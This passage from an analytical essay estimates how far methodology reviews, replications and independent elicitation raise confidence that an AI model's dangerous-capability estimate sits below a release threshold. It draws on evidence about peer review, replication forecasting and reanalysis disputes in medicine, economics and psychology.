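| Chance of catching a visible design flaw (assumed) | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Chance of catching a hidden execution fault (assumed) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Chance of catching an untried strategy (assumed) | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Chance of catching a wrong estimate overall | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Chance that a wrong estimate passes, $b$ | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
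| Likelihood ratio, $a/b$ | 1.4 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Probability that the estimate is right after a pass | 85% | 85% | 92% |

The review catches a wrong estimate with probability $0.4\times0.6+0.3\times0.1+0.3\times0.3=0.36$, so a wrong estimate passes with probability 0.64. The likelihood ratio is therefore $0.9/0.64\approx1.4$, and a pass raises the odds that the estimate is correct from 4 to about 5.6.

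So a successful review moves the probability from 80% to 85%. That is worth a few days of reading, but most people would expect "confirmed" to mean more. Same-method replication does no better, even though it takes much more work. It is excellent at finding execution faults but finds almost nothing else, because a faithful copy uses the same design and the same list of strategies.

The two checks differ, though, in which errors they are likely to miss. If an estimate is wrong despite passing a review, there is a 42% chance that a hidden execution fault is to blame. If it is wrong despite passing a replication, the chance is 5%, and a design flaw becomes the most likely explanation. In its earlier framework, as quoted in the essay on the framework's rewriting, OpenAI promised audits "either by reproducing findings or by reviewing methodology". On these numbers, either would raise confidence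 by the same amount, but a review is not an adequate substitute for a replication when the concern is execution faults.

A failed check should change a belief more than a passed one. The probability that the estimate is right drops to 53% if it fails the review and to 36% if it fails independent elicitation. Both figures allow for false alarms. If the outsiders who ran the elicitation then confirm that their success was genuine and within the attacker's budget, the probability drops to zero.

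The gpt-oss review does not fully fit these assumptions because it took place before the main run. A mistaken objection at that stage creates unnecessary work for the developer but does not cause a correct estimate to be rejected, so $a$ rises to 1. If the developer fixes every real fault that the reviewers find, and abandons the claim if the repaired experiment crosses the threshold, the ratio is $1/0.64\approx1.6$ and the probability reaches 86%. If it fixes only half of them, the probability is 83%. By its own count, OpenAI acted on half of the recommendations, but the share of faults it fixed may differ.

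### When the ranking changes

Review and replication tie here only because of the inputs chosen. If untried strategies stay at 30% of the errors, passing a review is stronger evidence than passing a replication when hidden execution faults make up less than about 32% of the errors, and weaker evidence when they make up more. The next table shows the probability that the estimate is right after it passes each check, with one assumption changed at a time.

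| Assumption changed | Methodology review | Same-method replication | Independent elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 85% | 92% |
| Design flaws cause 60% of errors, the others 20% each | 87% | 83% | 92% |
| Execution faults cause 60%, the others 20% each | 83% | 90% | 93% |
| Untried strategies cause 60%, the others 20% each | 84% | 83% | 91% |
| Good logs let reviewers catch half of execution faults | 87% | 85% | 92% |
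| The outside team is weak (catches 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 of the three faults) | 85% | 85% | 82% |

With a strong outside team, independent elicitation ranks first for every mix of errors in the table. Replication would overtake it only if execution faults caused more than about 85% of errors, assuming the other two causes split the rest equally. With a weak team, independent elicitation ranks last, and OpenAI's defense of its decision on gpt-oss amounts to the claim that this bottom row describes the real world. If a weak team did cross the threshold, though, the result would be more alarming because the team was weak.

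The detection rates are the most doubtful numbers here. The assumed 0.6 chance that reviewers catch a visible flaw may well be too high, since reviewers in other fields miss many of the errors that experimenters plant in papers. Halving it lowers the review's result from 85% to 83%.

### Why different checks work well together

Now suppose the estimate passes both a review and a same-method replication, and that the two miss a fault independently of each other once the type of fault is given. The chance that a wrong estimate gets past both is

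$$0.4(0.4)(0.9)+0.3(0.9)(0.1)+0.3(0.7)(0.9)=0.36$$

A right estimate passes both checks with probability $0.9\times0.9=0.81$, so the ratio is $0.81/0.36=2.25$ and the probability that the estimate is right rises to 90%. Multiplying the separate ratios would give only 1.9 and 88%. Passing both checks is stronger evidence than it would be if the checks were independent over all faults, because each tends to catch faults the other misses.

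Software engineers worked out the general rule some time ago. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, write $\theta_A(i)$ for the chance that procedure $A$ misses fault $i$. Averaged over faults, the chance that procedures $A$ and $B$ both miss is

$$E[\theta_A\theta_B]=E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B]+\mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

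If the faults that are hard for $A$ to find are easy for $B$, the covariance is negative, and the two checks together miss fewer faults than they would if their misses were independent. If $B$ repeats $A$, the covariance becomes the variance of $\theta_A$, which cannot be negative. Repeating a check therefore misses more faults than independence would imply, unless every fault is equally hard to find. A fault that the first reviewer missed is probably hard for other reviewers to find too.

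In the worked example, a second replication after a successful first one raises the probability by only half a percentage point, to 85.0%. Two reviews bring the probability to 88%, and one review plus one replication brings it to 90%.

Littlewood and colleagues illustrated the rule with an experiment on simulated railway-signalling programs. Each program contained eight planted faults of kinds that engineers had made in practice. Computer science students learned either to check the code by reading it or to test the program by running it, and the analysis covered 27 checkers and 36 testers. In the second program, 15% of the checkers and 94% of the testers missed one fault. Another fault was missed by 81% of the checkers and 28% of the testers. The estimated share of faults that both people in each pair missed was as follows.

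| Pair | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Two checkers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One checker and one tester | 19.9% | 17.9% |

In the first program, the mixed pair did best even though the two methods' difficulties were slightly positively correlated, so checks can be worth combining even when their strengths are not exactly opposite. The experiment used students and only sixteen faults across the two programs, and an attack strategy that nobody has thought of is not much like a fault already in the code. Still, a methodology review relies on reading and a replication on running, and the experiment supports the idea that the two find different things.

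After both checks have passed, untried strategies make up 53% of the possible errors, up from 30% at the start. If independent elicitation also passes, the probability rises to about 96%, provided the independence assumption holds.

### Shared blind spots

A review and a replication may not be independent checks. The reviewer and the replication team may read the same description of the attacker, use the same laboratory questions and accept the same undisclosed definition of High. If the flaw lies in something they share, both will miss it. Engineers have long built critical systems from several differently designed versions of the same software. *Modelling software design diversity*, by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, reports clear evidence that this improves reliability but no agreement on how much.

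Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, studied how much a second argument should add to confidence in a claim. Their example claim was that a safety system fails less than once in a thousand demands. One leg of the argument was a run of tests without failures, which depends on an "oracle" that decides whether each output is correct. The other was a formal proof that the program meets its specification. In a reasonably plausible example, adding the second leg cut the remaining doubt to a third. But a wrong specification makes a wrong oracle more likely, so the two legs are not independent, and they advise skepticism toward claims that two arguments, each giving 90% confidence, together give 99%.

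Littlewood and Wright also found that an entirely supportive second leg can sometimes lower confidence, though they take no position on whether this happens when real experts judge real systems. The worked example can produce the same effect. Suppose the blind spots overlap completely, so that a review misses every fault that independent elicitation misses. After a passed independent elicitation, the odds that the estimate is right are 12 to 1. A wrong estimate that has got this far is certain to pass the review, whereas a right one passes only 90% of the time. A successful review therefore lowers the odds slightly, to 10.8 to 1. The practical lesson is probably that a second opinion with the same blind spots adds almost nothing.

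A flaw shared by every available check also limits confidence. Suppose 20% of wrong estimates are wrong because the harmless stand-in tests do not track real danger, and no outsider can detect this. Then $b$ cannot fall below 0.2, however many checks the estimate passes, and starting odds of 4 to 1 can never rise above a probability of about 95%. Going higher would require examining the tests themselves rather than rerunning them, for instance with a study of what novices manage to do in a real laboratory.

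### Distance from the threshold

So far the starting odds have been the same for every estimate, but they should depend on the margin $T-L$, the distance between the best score and the threshold. The estimate is wrong when the elicitation gap, $C^*(B)-L$, is larger than the margin.

For illustration, we assume the gap follows an exponential distribution (small gaps are common, large ones increasingly rare) with a mean of 5 percentage points. The chance that the gap exceeds the margin is then $e^{-(T-L)/5}$. The last column gives the likelihood ratio that outside checks would need to provide to reach 95% confidence.

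| Margin below the threshold | Chance that the estimate is wrong | Likelihood ratio needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 67% | 39 |
| 5 points | 37% | 11 |
| 10 points | 14% | 3.0 |
| 15 points | 5% | None |

One successful independent elicitation of the strength assumed earlier is just enough when the margin is 10 points, but all three checks together are not enough when it is 5 points, since their combined ratio is about 5.9. The checks are also less reliable near the threshold. If repeated scores vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 3 points, and a correct estimate is 2 points below the threshold, about one rerun in four will score above it. Wallace and colleagues report that some of their own confidence intervals are several points wide.

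Their two domains differ in how close models were to the High threshold. They judged existing frontier models to be "solidly below" High in cybersecurity. In biology, OpenAI was already treating another product, ChatGPT Agent, as High, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b did about as well as o3 on average on SecureBio's four tests. The biology claim therefore needed more outside evidence than the cybersecurity claim. It is hard to say how much more, because OpenAI has not defined the threshold precisely. According to the essay on the framework, the definition of High does not specify whether the model must enable 0.01% of novices to create a biological threat or all of them.

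When a case is close, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework provides for "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or resource-intensive outside evaluations, if the Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence before making a recommendation. With Astra, OpenAI tightened its security while the question was still open. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also began monitoring all use of the model with tools. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that it strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions before releasing Astra on September 3. A developer about to publish weights has no such intermediate step and can only delay the release until it is sure enough.

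A wide margin is reassuring only if the experiment worked, because $L$ comes from the same run that outsiders are trying to check. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a fault ruined the training, so the scores don't show what a competent attacker would get. A wider margin does not reduce that chance, since a ruined run can land any distance below the threshold. When a result is far below the threshold, rerunning enough of the training to show that it worked as the developer thinks it did may therefore be the most valuable outside check, even though it is fairly modest.

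## How well reviewers find faults by reading

The worked example assumed that a methodology review catches a visible design flaw 60% of the time. Nobody seems to have measured this rate for AI experiments, but medical journals have measured a similar one by planting errors in papers and counting how many their reviewers report.

### Planted errors

Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that a general medical journal had already accepted, altered it to contain eight weaknesses, and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. The study mainly tested whether reviewers do better when they can't see who wrote a paper or when they must sign their reports. Neither made a significant difference. Reviewers in one group didn't know they were in a study, and their results were not significantly different either.

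*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) describes a larger trial that the BMJ ran. The researchers took three published reports of randomized trials, disguised them, and put nine major and five minor errors into each. About 600 reviewers agreed to take part. After reviewing the first paper, one group attended a day-long workshop, another received a self-teaching package, and a third got no training. The second paper followed two to three months later and the third about six months after that.

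| Major errors found, out of nine | No training | Workshop | Self-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| First paper (before training) | about 2.6 | about 2.6 | about 2.6 |
| Second paper | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
| Third paper | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.37 |

Reviewers found roughly 30% of the major errors. Training helped them find up to one more on the second paper, but by the third paper the advantage was no longer statistically significant after adjustment. Other evidence on training is similarly weak. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research, concluded that training may slightly help reviewers detect errors. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016) pooled four trials of training, mentoring and feedback and found no effect on the quality of reviewers' reports, though the margin of error was wide.

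Some errors were much easier to find than others. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) later analyzed the BMJ trial in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*. They reported that the most commonly noticed error in all three papers was biased randomization, a faulty way of assigning participants to groups. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had noticed it. Reviewers were especially likely to miss errors related to the study's context. Biased randomization is a textbook fault, and the nearest equivalent in an AI experiment is probably a test whose answers are online. A developer's failure to imagine the right attacker is closer to an error of context.

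The detection rate per error is a better guide than the reviewers' verdicts, because a single fault may make a worst-case estimate wrong. Most reviewers reached the right verdict, and even without training, 76% recommended rejecting the second paper. But a reviewer could miss most of the nine major errors and still find enough to recommend rejection.

That rate may understate what reviewers can do. Schroter and colleagues suspected that some reviewers stopped looking once they had found enough to justify rejection, and the papers were often outside the reviewers' specialties. OpenAI, by contrast, asked METR's reviewers to suggest as many useful improvements as they could. But the rate may also overstate what reviewers can do, because about half of the invited BMJ reviewers declined to take part, and those who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors than those who stayed.

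Besides noticing errors in the methods, reviewers have to judge the last stage of a worst-case experiment, which is the argument from scores to a conclusion. They can miss a bad argument too. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* cites an earlier study in which 68% of reviewers of a fictitious manuscript did not realize that the results failed to support the conclusions.

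### What a checklist adds

Planted-error studies count the faults that reviewers find but usually not their false alarms, and calculating a likelihood ratio requires both. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues, 2019) measured both for a narrower task, using 119 manuscripts of randomized trials as first submitted. Pairs of experienced reviewers decided whether each manuscript adequately reported eight important items, such as harms to patients, and whether its main outcome had changed since the trial was registered. The study compared their judgments with the journals' original peer reviews and with the judgments of junior researchers who had never reviewed a trial but had taken a short online course and had a checklist.

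| | Usual peer review | Junior researcher with checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Real problems flagged | 19% | 84% |
| False alarms where there was no problem | 20% | 37% |
| Likelihood ratio when the reader raises no problem | 1.0 | 3.8 |

The usual reviewers were about as likely to complain about a well-reported item as about a badly reported one, so their silence was no evidence that the reporting was adequate, even though each manuscript had 2.5 of them on average. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the journals' reviewers, because the juniors had only this one job, while the reviewers had many others and may have noticed omissions they did not mention. It also concerns missing information, which is easier to put on a checklist than poor design.

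Still, the size of the difference suggests that "please review our methods" is a bad instruction. A reviewer of a worst-case experiment would probably do better with specific questions, such as whether the developer counted refusals separately or whether scores were still rising at the largest budget. Specific questions work better on some topics than others, though. The checklist was excellent for trial registration, but when the question was about harms, the junior reviewers flagged nearly every manuscript, good or bad.

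Changing the planned outcome is the fault most relevant to gpt-oss. Junior researchers caught 61% of these changes, and the usual reviewers caught 11%. Anyone can check for such a change if a public register records what the researchers originally planned to measure. OpenAI's reviewers had no such record, because the company did not disclose its preregistered thresholds.

### Forecasting replications from the paper

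Another way to test readers is to ask them to predict, mainly from the published paper, whether a finding will hold up when other researchers repeat the study. Their predictions are then checked against the result of the replication.

Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015), in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, had psychologists trade contracts that each paid out if a particular finding replicated. A contract's price served as the group's estimate of the probability of replication. If a price above 50% counts as predicting success, the market was right about 29 of 41 findings, or 71%. A survey of the traders before the market opened was right 58% of the time, which is not significantly better than chance. But only 16 of the findings replicated, so predicting failure every time, which requires no reading, would have been right 61% of the time.

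Forecasters did better with 21 social science experiments. *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments* (Camerer, Dreber and colleagues, 2018) found that 13 replicated and that the prediction market had been right about 18. In an earlier economics project, the market gave all 18 studies a better than even chance of replicating, and 11 did, so it did no better than always predicting success. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) found that the markets were right about 73% of 103 findings across four such projects.

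Much of this skill may come from simple cues. In the large psychology project that Dreber and colleagues used, findings with an original p-value below 0.001 replicated 63% of the time, compared with 18% for those above 0.04. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect.) Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, trained a statistical model on features such as sample size and effect size. It classified about 70% of studies correctly, which is close to the markets' accuracy.

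SCORE, a program of the US defense research agency DARPA, tried to make such forecasts on a larger scale. One of its teams, repliCATS, had people judge a claim privately, discuss it in a group and then revise their estimates. This method classified 84% of claims correctly in a small validation study (Fraser et al., 2023). *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci et al., 2024) compared forecasts with 29 new replications and found lower accuracy. Experienced participants classified 61% of the claims correctly and beginners 69%, a difference that could easily be chance. The COVID-19 claims came from a new area of research, so they are probably the better comparison for AI.

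If a reader is right 73% of the time about both true and false claims, that reader's approval has a likelihood ratio of $0.73/0.27\approx2.7$. This is almost as good as the independent elicitation in the worked example, and much better than the review. But using this figure for gpt-oss would be a mistake, because the markets pooled the opinions of dozens of people who knew roughly how often findings in their field fail and which kinds fail most. AI reviewers have no comparable record to learn from, since hardly anyone has repeated a worst-case experiment. Cues such as a wide margin below the threshold, or a score that stopped rising long before the budget ran out, may be useful, but nobody yet knows how predictive they are.

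The forecasters were also answering an easier question, whether the same procedure would give a similar result again. A perfect forecast would be as informative as a same-method replication, so it would reveal very little about attack strategies that the developer never tried.

### Review before the final run

Journal reviewers usually see a study after it is finished. If they find that the control group was badly chosen, the authors can admit it or withdraw the paper, but can't easily choose another group. OpenAI's reviewers could ask for changes before the main run and question the researchers directly.

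Some journals offer a format with the same advantage, called a registered report. Researchers submit their question, methods and planned analysis before collecting data. Reviewers criticize the plan, the researchers revise it, and the journal then promises to publish the study whatever the results. After the data are in, reviewers check that the researchers followed the plan and that the conclusions fit the results.

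*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. In *Initial evidence of research quality of registered reports compared with the standard publishing model* (Soderberg, Errington and colleagues, 2021), 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 comparable papers. The registered reports scored higher on average on all 19 measures, including the rigor of the methods.

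Neither study assigned researchers to a format at random. Careful researchers may prefer registered reports, and people may use them for riskier hypotheses. It is also hard to say how much of the difference comes from early criticism and how much from the promise to publish, but the promise must explain a good part of the 44%, because it removes the reason to hide or reinterpret a disappointing result.

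The gpt-oss review included early criticism but lacked most of the format's other features, including a public plan and a promise to publish regardless of the result. These omissions matter because a developer that wants to release a model would prefer to find that it doesn't cross the threshold, whereas in psychology the convenient result is usually an effect. If the full format worked as well for worst-case experiments as it does in psychology, we would expect more reports of models that crossed the threshold.

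Being able to ask questions probably helps too, though the evidence is indirect and comes from a study of how AI safety researchers judge proposals.

### Judging AI safety proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) introduces a test of whether AI models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

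At first the researchers agreed only 53% of the time about which proposal was better, barely more than chance. After discussion, agreement across all the revised judgments was 49%, but it was 68% where the person judging reported strong confidence. The final test has 92 pairs and includes only confident judgments in which the two scores differ by at least two points. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with the preferred answer on these pairs 77% of the time. That figure therefore describes clear cases, but a reviewer of a real experiment must also judge unclear ones.

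The recorded discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. A conversation with the authors can clear up both problems. In another 23% the researchers had different expectations about how the world works, such as how well a technique would generalize. An hour of questions is less likely to resolve these differences, and judging how far an attacker could push a model depends heavily on such expectations. However, the researchers had only about six minutes per proposal before the discussion, so longer reviews may well produce better agreement.

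AI models did worse. The best model Baig and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the preferred answer 60% of the time, and all the others scored within the range expected from guessing. At low reasoning effort, Fable 5 matched it only 48% of the time. It was the only model that improved with more reasoning both when comparing two proposals and when scoring them one at a time.

TASTE measures agreement with expert preferences on a task of ranking ideas rather than finding faults. Nobody carried out the proposed research, so the test cannot show whether the experts' favorites would have worked. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to methodology review, with 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from conference submissions. But its labels are the soundness scores that conference reviewers gave, so a model could lose marks for noticing a flaw the reviewers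 missed.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested models by the results of their experiments instead. Models designed a series of experiments on eight AI research problems, and a separate coding agent ran them. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the best human expert's score with less than half the computing the expert needed. So the poor scores on TASTE do not show that models lack judgment about experiments. But the models in TasteVal could learn from each result before choosing the next experiment, which someone reviewing a document can't do. For now, there is better evidence for using AI to help run an outside elicitation than for using it to approve a developer's write-up.

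### New inputs for the worked example

The next table shows the worked example with these rates. The other assumptions are unchanged, including the 80% starting probability and the review's chances of catching execution faults (0.1) and untried strategies (0.3).

| Review | Chance of catching a visible flaw | False alarms | Likelihood ratio | Probability after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumption | 0.60 | 10% | 1.4 | 85% |
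| One reader at the planted-error rate | 0.30 | 10% | 1.2 | 83% |
| The same reader with more false alarms | 0.30 | 20% | 1.1 | 81% |
| Three readers who miss flaws independently | 0.66 | 10% | 1.5 | 85% |
| Three readers, with some flaws hard for everyone | 0.43 | 10% | 1.3 | 84% |
| Checklist, false alarms left standing | 0.84 | 37% | 1.2 | 82% |
| Checklist, most false alarms cleared up | 0.84 | 10% | 1.7 | 87% |

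The original 0.6 is too high for one reader but reasonable for three, which is how many outside reviewers OpenAI had. If each has a 30% chance of catching a flaw, independently of the others, the chance that at least one catches it is $1-0.7^3\approx0.66$. But real readers tend to miss the same flaws. In the fifth row, I assume that a third of flaws are easy (each reader catches them 80% of the time) and the rest are hard (5%). Each reader still catches 30% of flaws on average, but three together catch only 43%.

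The checklist rows are the most speculative because their rates come from a study of reporting. They suggest why it is useful for reviewers to talk with the developer. A reviewer using a checklist finds many more real problems but also raises many false ones. With the checklist alone, a pass is worth about as much as a pass from one ordinary reader. If the developer can answer the mistaken objections with evidence, most of the false alarms disappear and the extra detections remain.

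The 0.3 for untried strategies has less support than any other figure in the table. Planted errors are faults in what a paper describes, but reviewers must think of an untried strategy themselves because the paper doesn't mention it. Lowering the 0.3 to 0.1 reduces the figure for the single reader's pass from 83% to 81%.

Even a reviewer who caught every visible design flaw would raise the probability only to 88%, because in this example 60% of wrong estimates have some other cause. A specific objection can be much more useful than a pass. If a reviewer points out that the harness cut attempts short, the developer can check the logs and rerun the test instead of relying on the reviewer's accuracy.

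## Reanalysis and replication in economics and psychology

A reviewer who reads only the paper can't see a mistake in the spreadsheet behind it. Economists and psychologists have often gone further, by obtaining the original data and code or by repeating the study with new participants. Their best-documented disputes show which faults each check exposes.

### A spreadsheet error and two disputed choices

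In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published *Growth in a Time of Debt*, which compared growth in 20 rich countries at different levels of public debt. For 1946 to 2009, they reported average growth of 2.8% to 4.1% a year when debt was below 90% of GDP, and −0.1% when it was above. Politicians in the United States and Europe cited the paper in support of spending cuts.

Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, repeatedly failed to reproduce the figures, according to the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013). Reinhart and Rogoff had put their historical data online but had not said exactly which series, years and methods the paper used. On April 4, 2013, they shared the spreadsheet they had worked with. Eleven days later, Herndon and two professors posted a paper that explained where the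 −0.1% came from.

The journal version, *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* (Herndon, Ash and Pollin, 2013), describes three separate problems in Reinhart and Rogoff's calculation. A spreadsheet formula averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of 30 to 49, which dropped Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. The calculation also left out the first postwar years of Australia, Canada and New Zealand, when all three had very high debt and mostly grew well. Finally, Reinhart and Rogoff averaged each country's years before averaging across countries, so a country with one year of high debt counted as much as a country with 19.

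| Problems present in the calculation | Average growth with debt above 90% |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| Formula error only | 1.9% |
| Missing years only | 1.9% |
| Country weighting only | 1.9% |
| Formula error and missing years | 1.7% |
| Formula error and country weighting | 1.4% |
| Missing years and country weighting | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.0% |
| All three, plus a slip in copying one number | −0.1% |

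Each problem alone lowers the estimate by 0.3 points, but together they lower it by 2.2. Most of the difference comes from New Zealand. Four of its five high-debt years were missing, which left only 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%. The country weighting gave that year a seventh of the total weight. Growth in the other six countries in the calculation averaged about 1.2%.

The formula is the only one of the three problems that everybody agrees was a mistake, and it had the smallest effect. With all three problems present, the estimate is 0.0%. Correcting only the formula raises it to 0.3%, restoring only the missing years raises it to 1.4%, and changing only the weighting raises it to 1.7%.

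Reinhart and Rogoff acknowledged the formula error on the night they received the critique. *Reinhart and Rogoff: Responding to Our Critics* (2013) denied that they had left out data selectively and defended their weighting. Their *Errata* (2013) agreed that the formula error made a difference of 0.3 points. It also restored two of the missing New Zealand years, which raised the high-debt average to 1.0% or 2.0%, depending on the source for New Zealand's GDP. They added that they had always emphasized medians more than averages, and that the medians moved less. The high-debt median rose from 1.6% to 1.9% or 2.5%, compared with 2.9% in the next-lower debt category.

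Economists can reasonably disagree about the weighting. Herndon and colleagues accept that 19 consecutive British years may not provide 19 times as much evidence as one year in New Zealand. But the 2010 paper did not justify giving the two equal weight, and a striking result that depends on that choice is fragile.

A good reviewer might have asked about the weighting, but no reader could have found the truncated formula. Herndon's failure to reproduce the result from public data showed only that something was different. A team that retrained gpt-oss-120b from OpenAI's published description would face the same difficulty. If its model scored somewhat higher than OpenAI's but stayed below the High threshold, the team would need OpenAI's files to tell whether OpenAI had made an error or had trained the model less well.

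### The deworming dispute

In 2004 the economists Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer reported on a program that treated schoolchildren in western Kenya for intestinal worms. Of the 75 schools in the program, 25 received treatment in both 1998 and 1999, 25 only in 1999, and 25 in neither year. Miguel and Kremer estimated that treatment raised school attendance by 7.5 percentage points. Part of this increase was a spillover between schools, because treated children spread fewer worms to their neighbors.

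In *Re-analysis of health and educational impacts of a school-based deworming programme*, Aiken, Davey and colleagues (2015) obtained the original team's data and code and recalculated the main results using the same methods. They called this a "pure replication", though they collected no new data. Most results held up, but they found four coding errors, three of which affected the estimated spillover on attendance. In one, the program that counted the children living near each school included only the 12 nearest schools instead of every school within range.

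| Effect on attendance, in percentage points (standard error) | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Treated schools compared with untreated ones | 5.1 (2.2) | 5.7 (1.4) |
| Spillover between schools up to 6 km apart | 2.0 (1.3) | −1.7 (3.0) |
| Total for pupils who received the drugs | 7.5 (2.7) | 3.9 (3.2) |

The standard error measures how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance, and an estimate smaller than about twice its standard error is not statistically significant. The correction cut the headline figure by almost half and made it statistically insignificant, but it strengthened the simple comparison between schools.

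The original team accepted the corrections but not the conclusion. In *Deworming externalities and schooling impacts in Kenya*, Hicks, Kremer and Miguel (2015) argue that the corrected spillover estimate for schools 3 to 6 km apart is too noisy to be useful, and that the total should exclude it. Excluding it is statistically sensible, but they changed the calculation after seeing the corrected results, and they write that including the 3 to 6 km spillover might have made sense with the original data. The spillover within 3 km is still positive, though significant only at the 10% level.

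In a companion paper, a second *Re-analysis* subtitled "a statistical replication", Davey, Aiken and colleagues (2015) applied methods more common in epidemiology to the same data. They first analyzed the two years separately. In 1998 the odds of a child attending were 1.48 times as high in treated schools, but the margin of error was wide enough to include no effect. In 1999 they were 1.23 times as high, which was barely significant. When the researchers combined the years, the figure rose to 1.82 with a very narrow margin of error. They concluded that there was some evidence of better attendance, with a high risk of bias. Neither they nor Miguel and Kremer found any improvement in exam results.

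Hicks and colleagues objected that the reanalysis counted some schools as treated from January 1999, although treatment there began in March, and so misclassified a fifth of that year's observations. They also produced 32 alternative estimates, all positive and significant. These are good evidence that the result does not depend on choices such as which control variables to include. However, all 32 combine the two years, so they cannot settle whether combining them is right. *Worm Wars*, a World Bank blog post on the dispute, argues that the case for splitting the years is confused, because splitting is meant to avoid an assumption that matters mainly in studies without random assignment. Assignment in this trial was close to random but not fully so, because the researchers assigned schools in turn from a sorted list.

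Some of the remaining doubts concern the trial itself. There was no placebo, fieldworkers knew which schools had received treatment, schools received health lessons along with the pills, and a lot of data was missing. Reanalyzing the same records can't fix these problems, but a new trial could avoid them.

*The Case for Mass Treatment of Intestinal Helminths in Endemic Areas* reports that the original team had offered other scholars the data, with fully updated tables, since 2007. Many apparently used them for class exercises, and none contacted the team about the differences from the published results. The public dispute began only after an organization that funds impact evaluations paid for a reanalysis. A developer that shares its records makes a check possible, but someone still needs a reason to do it and publish the findings.

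### How often published code contains errors

These two cases became famous because something was wrong, so they don't show how common such faults are. The Institute for Replication, a network led by the economist Abel Brodeur, has collected better evidence. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur et al., 2026) reports reanalyses of 110 articles that leading journals published in 2022 and 2023. All the journals require authors to share data and code. Teams of researchers spent an average of 13 working days on each article.

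Using the original files, the teams reproduced the published results 85% of the time. In the other cases, some data or code was missing, the code didn't run, or it gave inconsistent results. The teams also found coding errors in about 25% of the studies, including large numbers of duplicated observations and wrong labels for who received a treatment.

These two findings are compatible because faulty code gives the same wrong answer each time it runs. Anyone who recalculated Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet would have got −0.1% again. To find an error, somebody has to read the code closely or rewrite it from scratch. In 23 cases the teams rewrote the analysis in different software and found major differences in three studies and minor ones in ten.

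The teams then tried other reasonable analyses of the same data. Of the originally significant estimates, 72% stayed significant and kept their direction. The share was 78% when a team changed how it measured the supposed cause, but only 45% when it changed how it measured the outcome. The typical effect size hardly changed, and only three studies lost all their significant results.

The sample is favorable, since its journals enforce data sharing and most journals do not. Brodeur and colleagues think 25% is probably too low, because many authors did not share their raw data or the code that cleaned it. More experienced teams also found less robust results, so some of the 72% may have passed as robust because reanalysts missed problems. Likewise, approval of a developer's experiment by outsiders who have never trained a large model is weaker evidence than approval by people who have.

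The error rate was about a quarter, even after peer review and in code that authors knew others would see, so it is hard to assume that a developer's internal training and testing code is free of errors. Most such errors would probably be harmless. Few of the errors in economics overturned a paper, and an error in a worst-case experiment matters only if it is large enough to close the gap between the estimate and the threshold.

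### Many analysts, one dataset

In the deworming dispute, two teams reached different conclusions from the same data. Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) studied this experimentally in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*. They gave 29 teams the same records of soccer players and referees and asked whether referees were more likely to show red cards to players with dark skin.

The teams estimated that dark-skinned players' odds of receiving a red card were between 0.89 and 2.93 times those of light-skinned players, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a significant effect in the expected direction and nine found no significant effect. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. Neither the analysts' expertise nor their colleagues' ratings of each analysis explained much of the spread in estimates, so it did not come mainly from a few incompetent teams.

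If a journal had commissioned only one of these reanalyses, it would have had about a one in three chance of getting a "failure". A single reanalysis that disagrees with the original is therefore weak evidence of a mistake, unless the reanalyst can point to an error that anyone with the file can confirm, such as the truncated formula.

OpenAI's biology results could produce the same kind of disagreement. The Tacit Knowledge test has two expert baselines, and the fine-tuned model's score falls between them, so two competent analysts with identical scores could report opposite conclusions about whether the model outperforms experts. They could avoid this by agreeing on the baseline before they see the scores, or by reporting both comparisons.

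### What new data revealed

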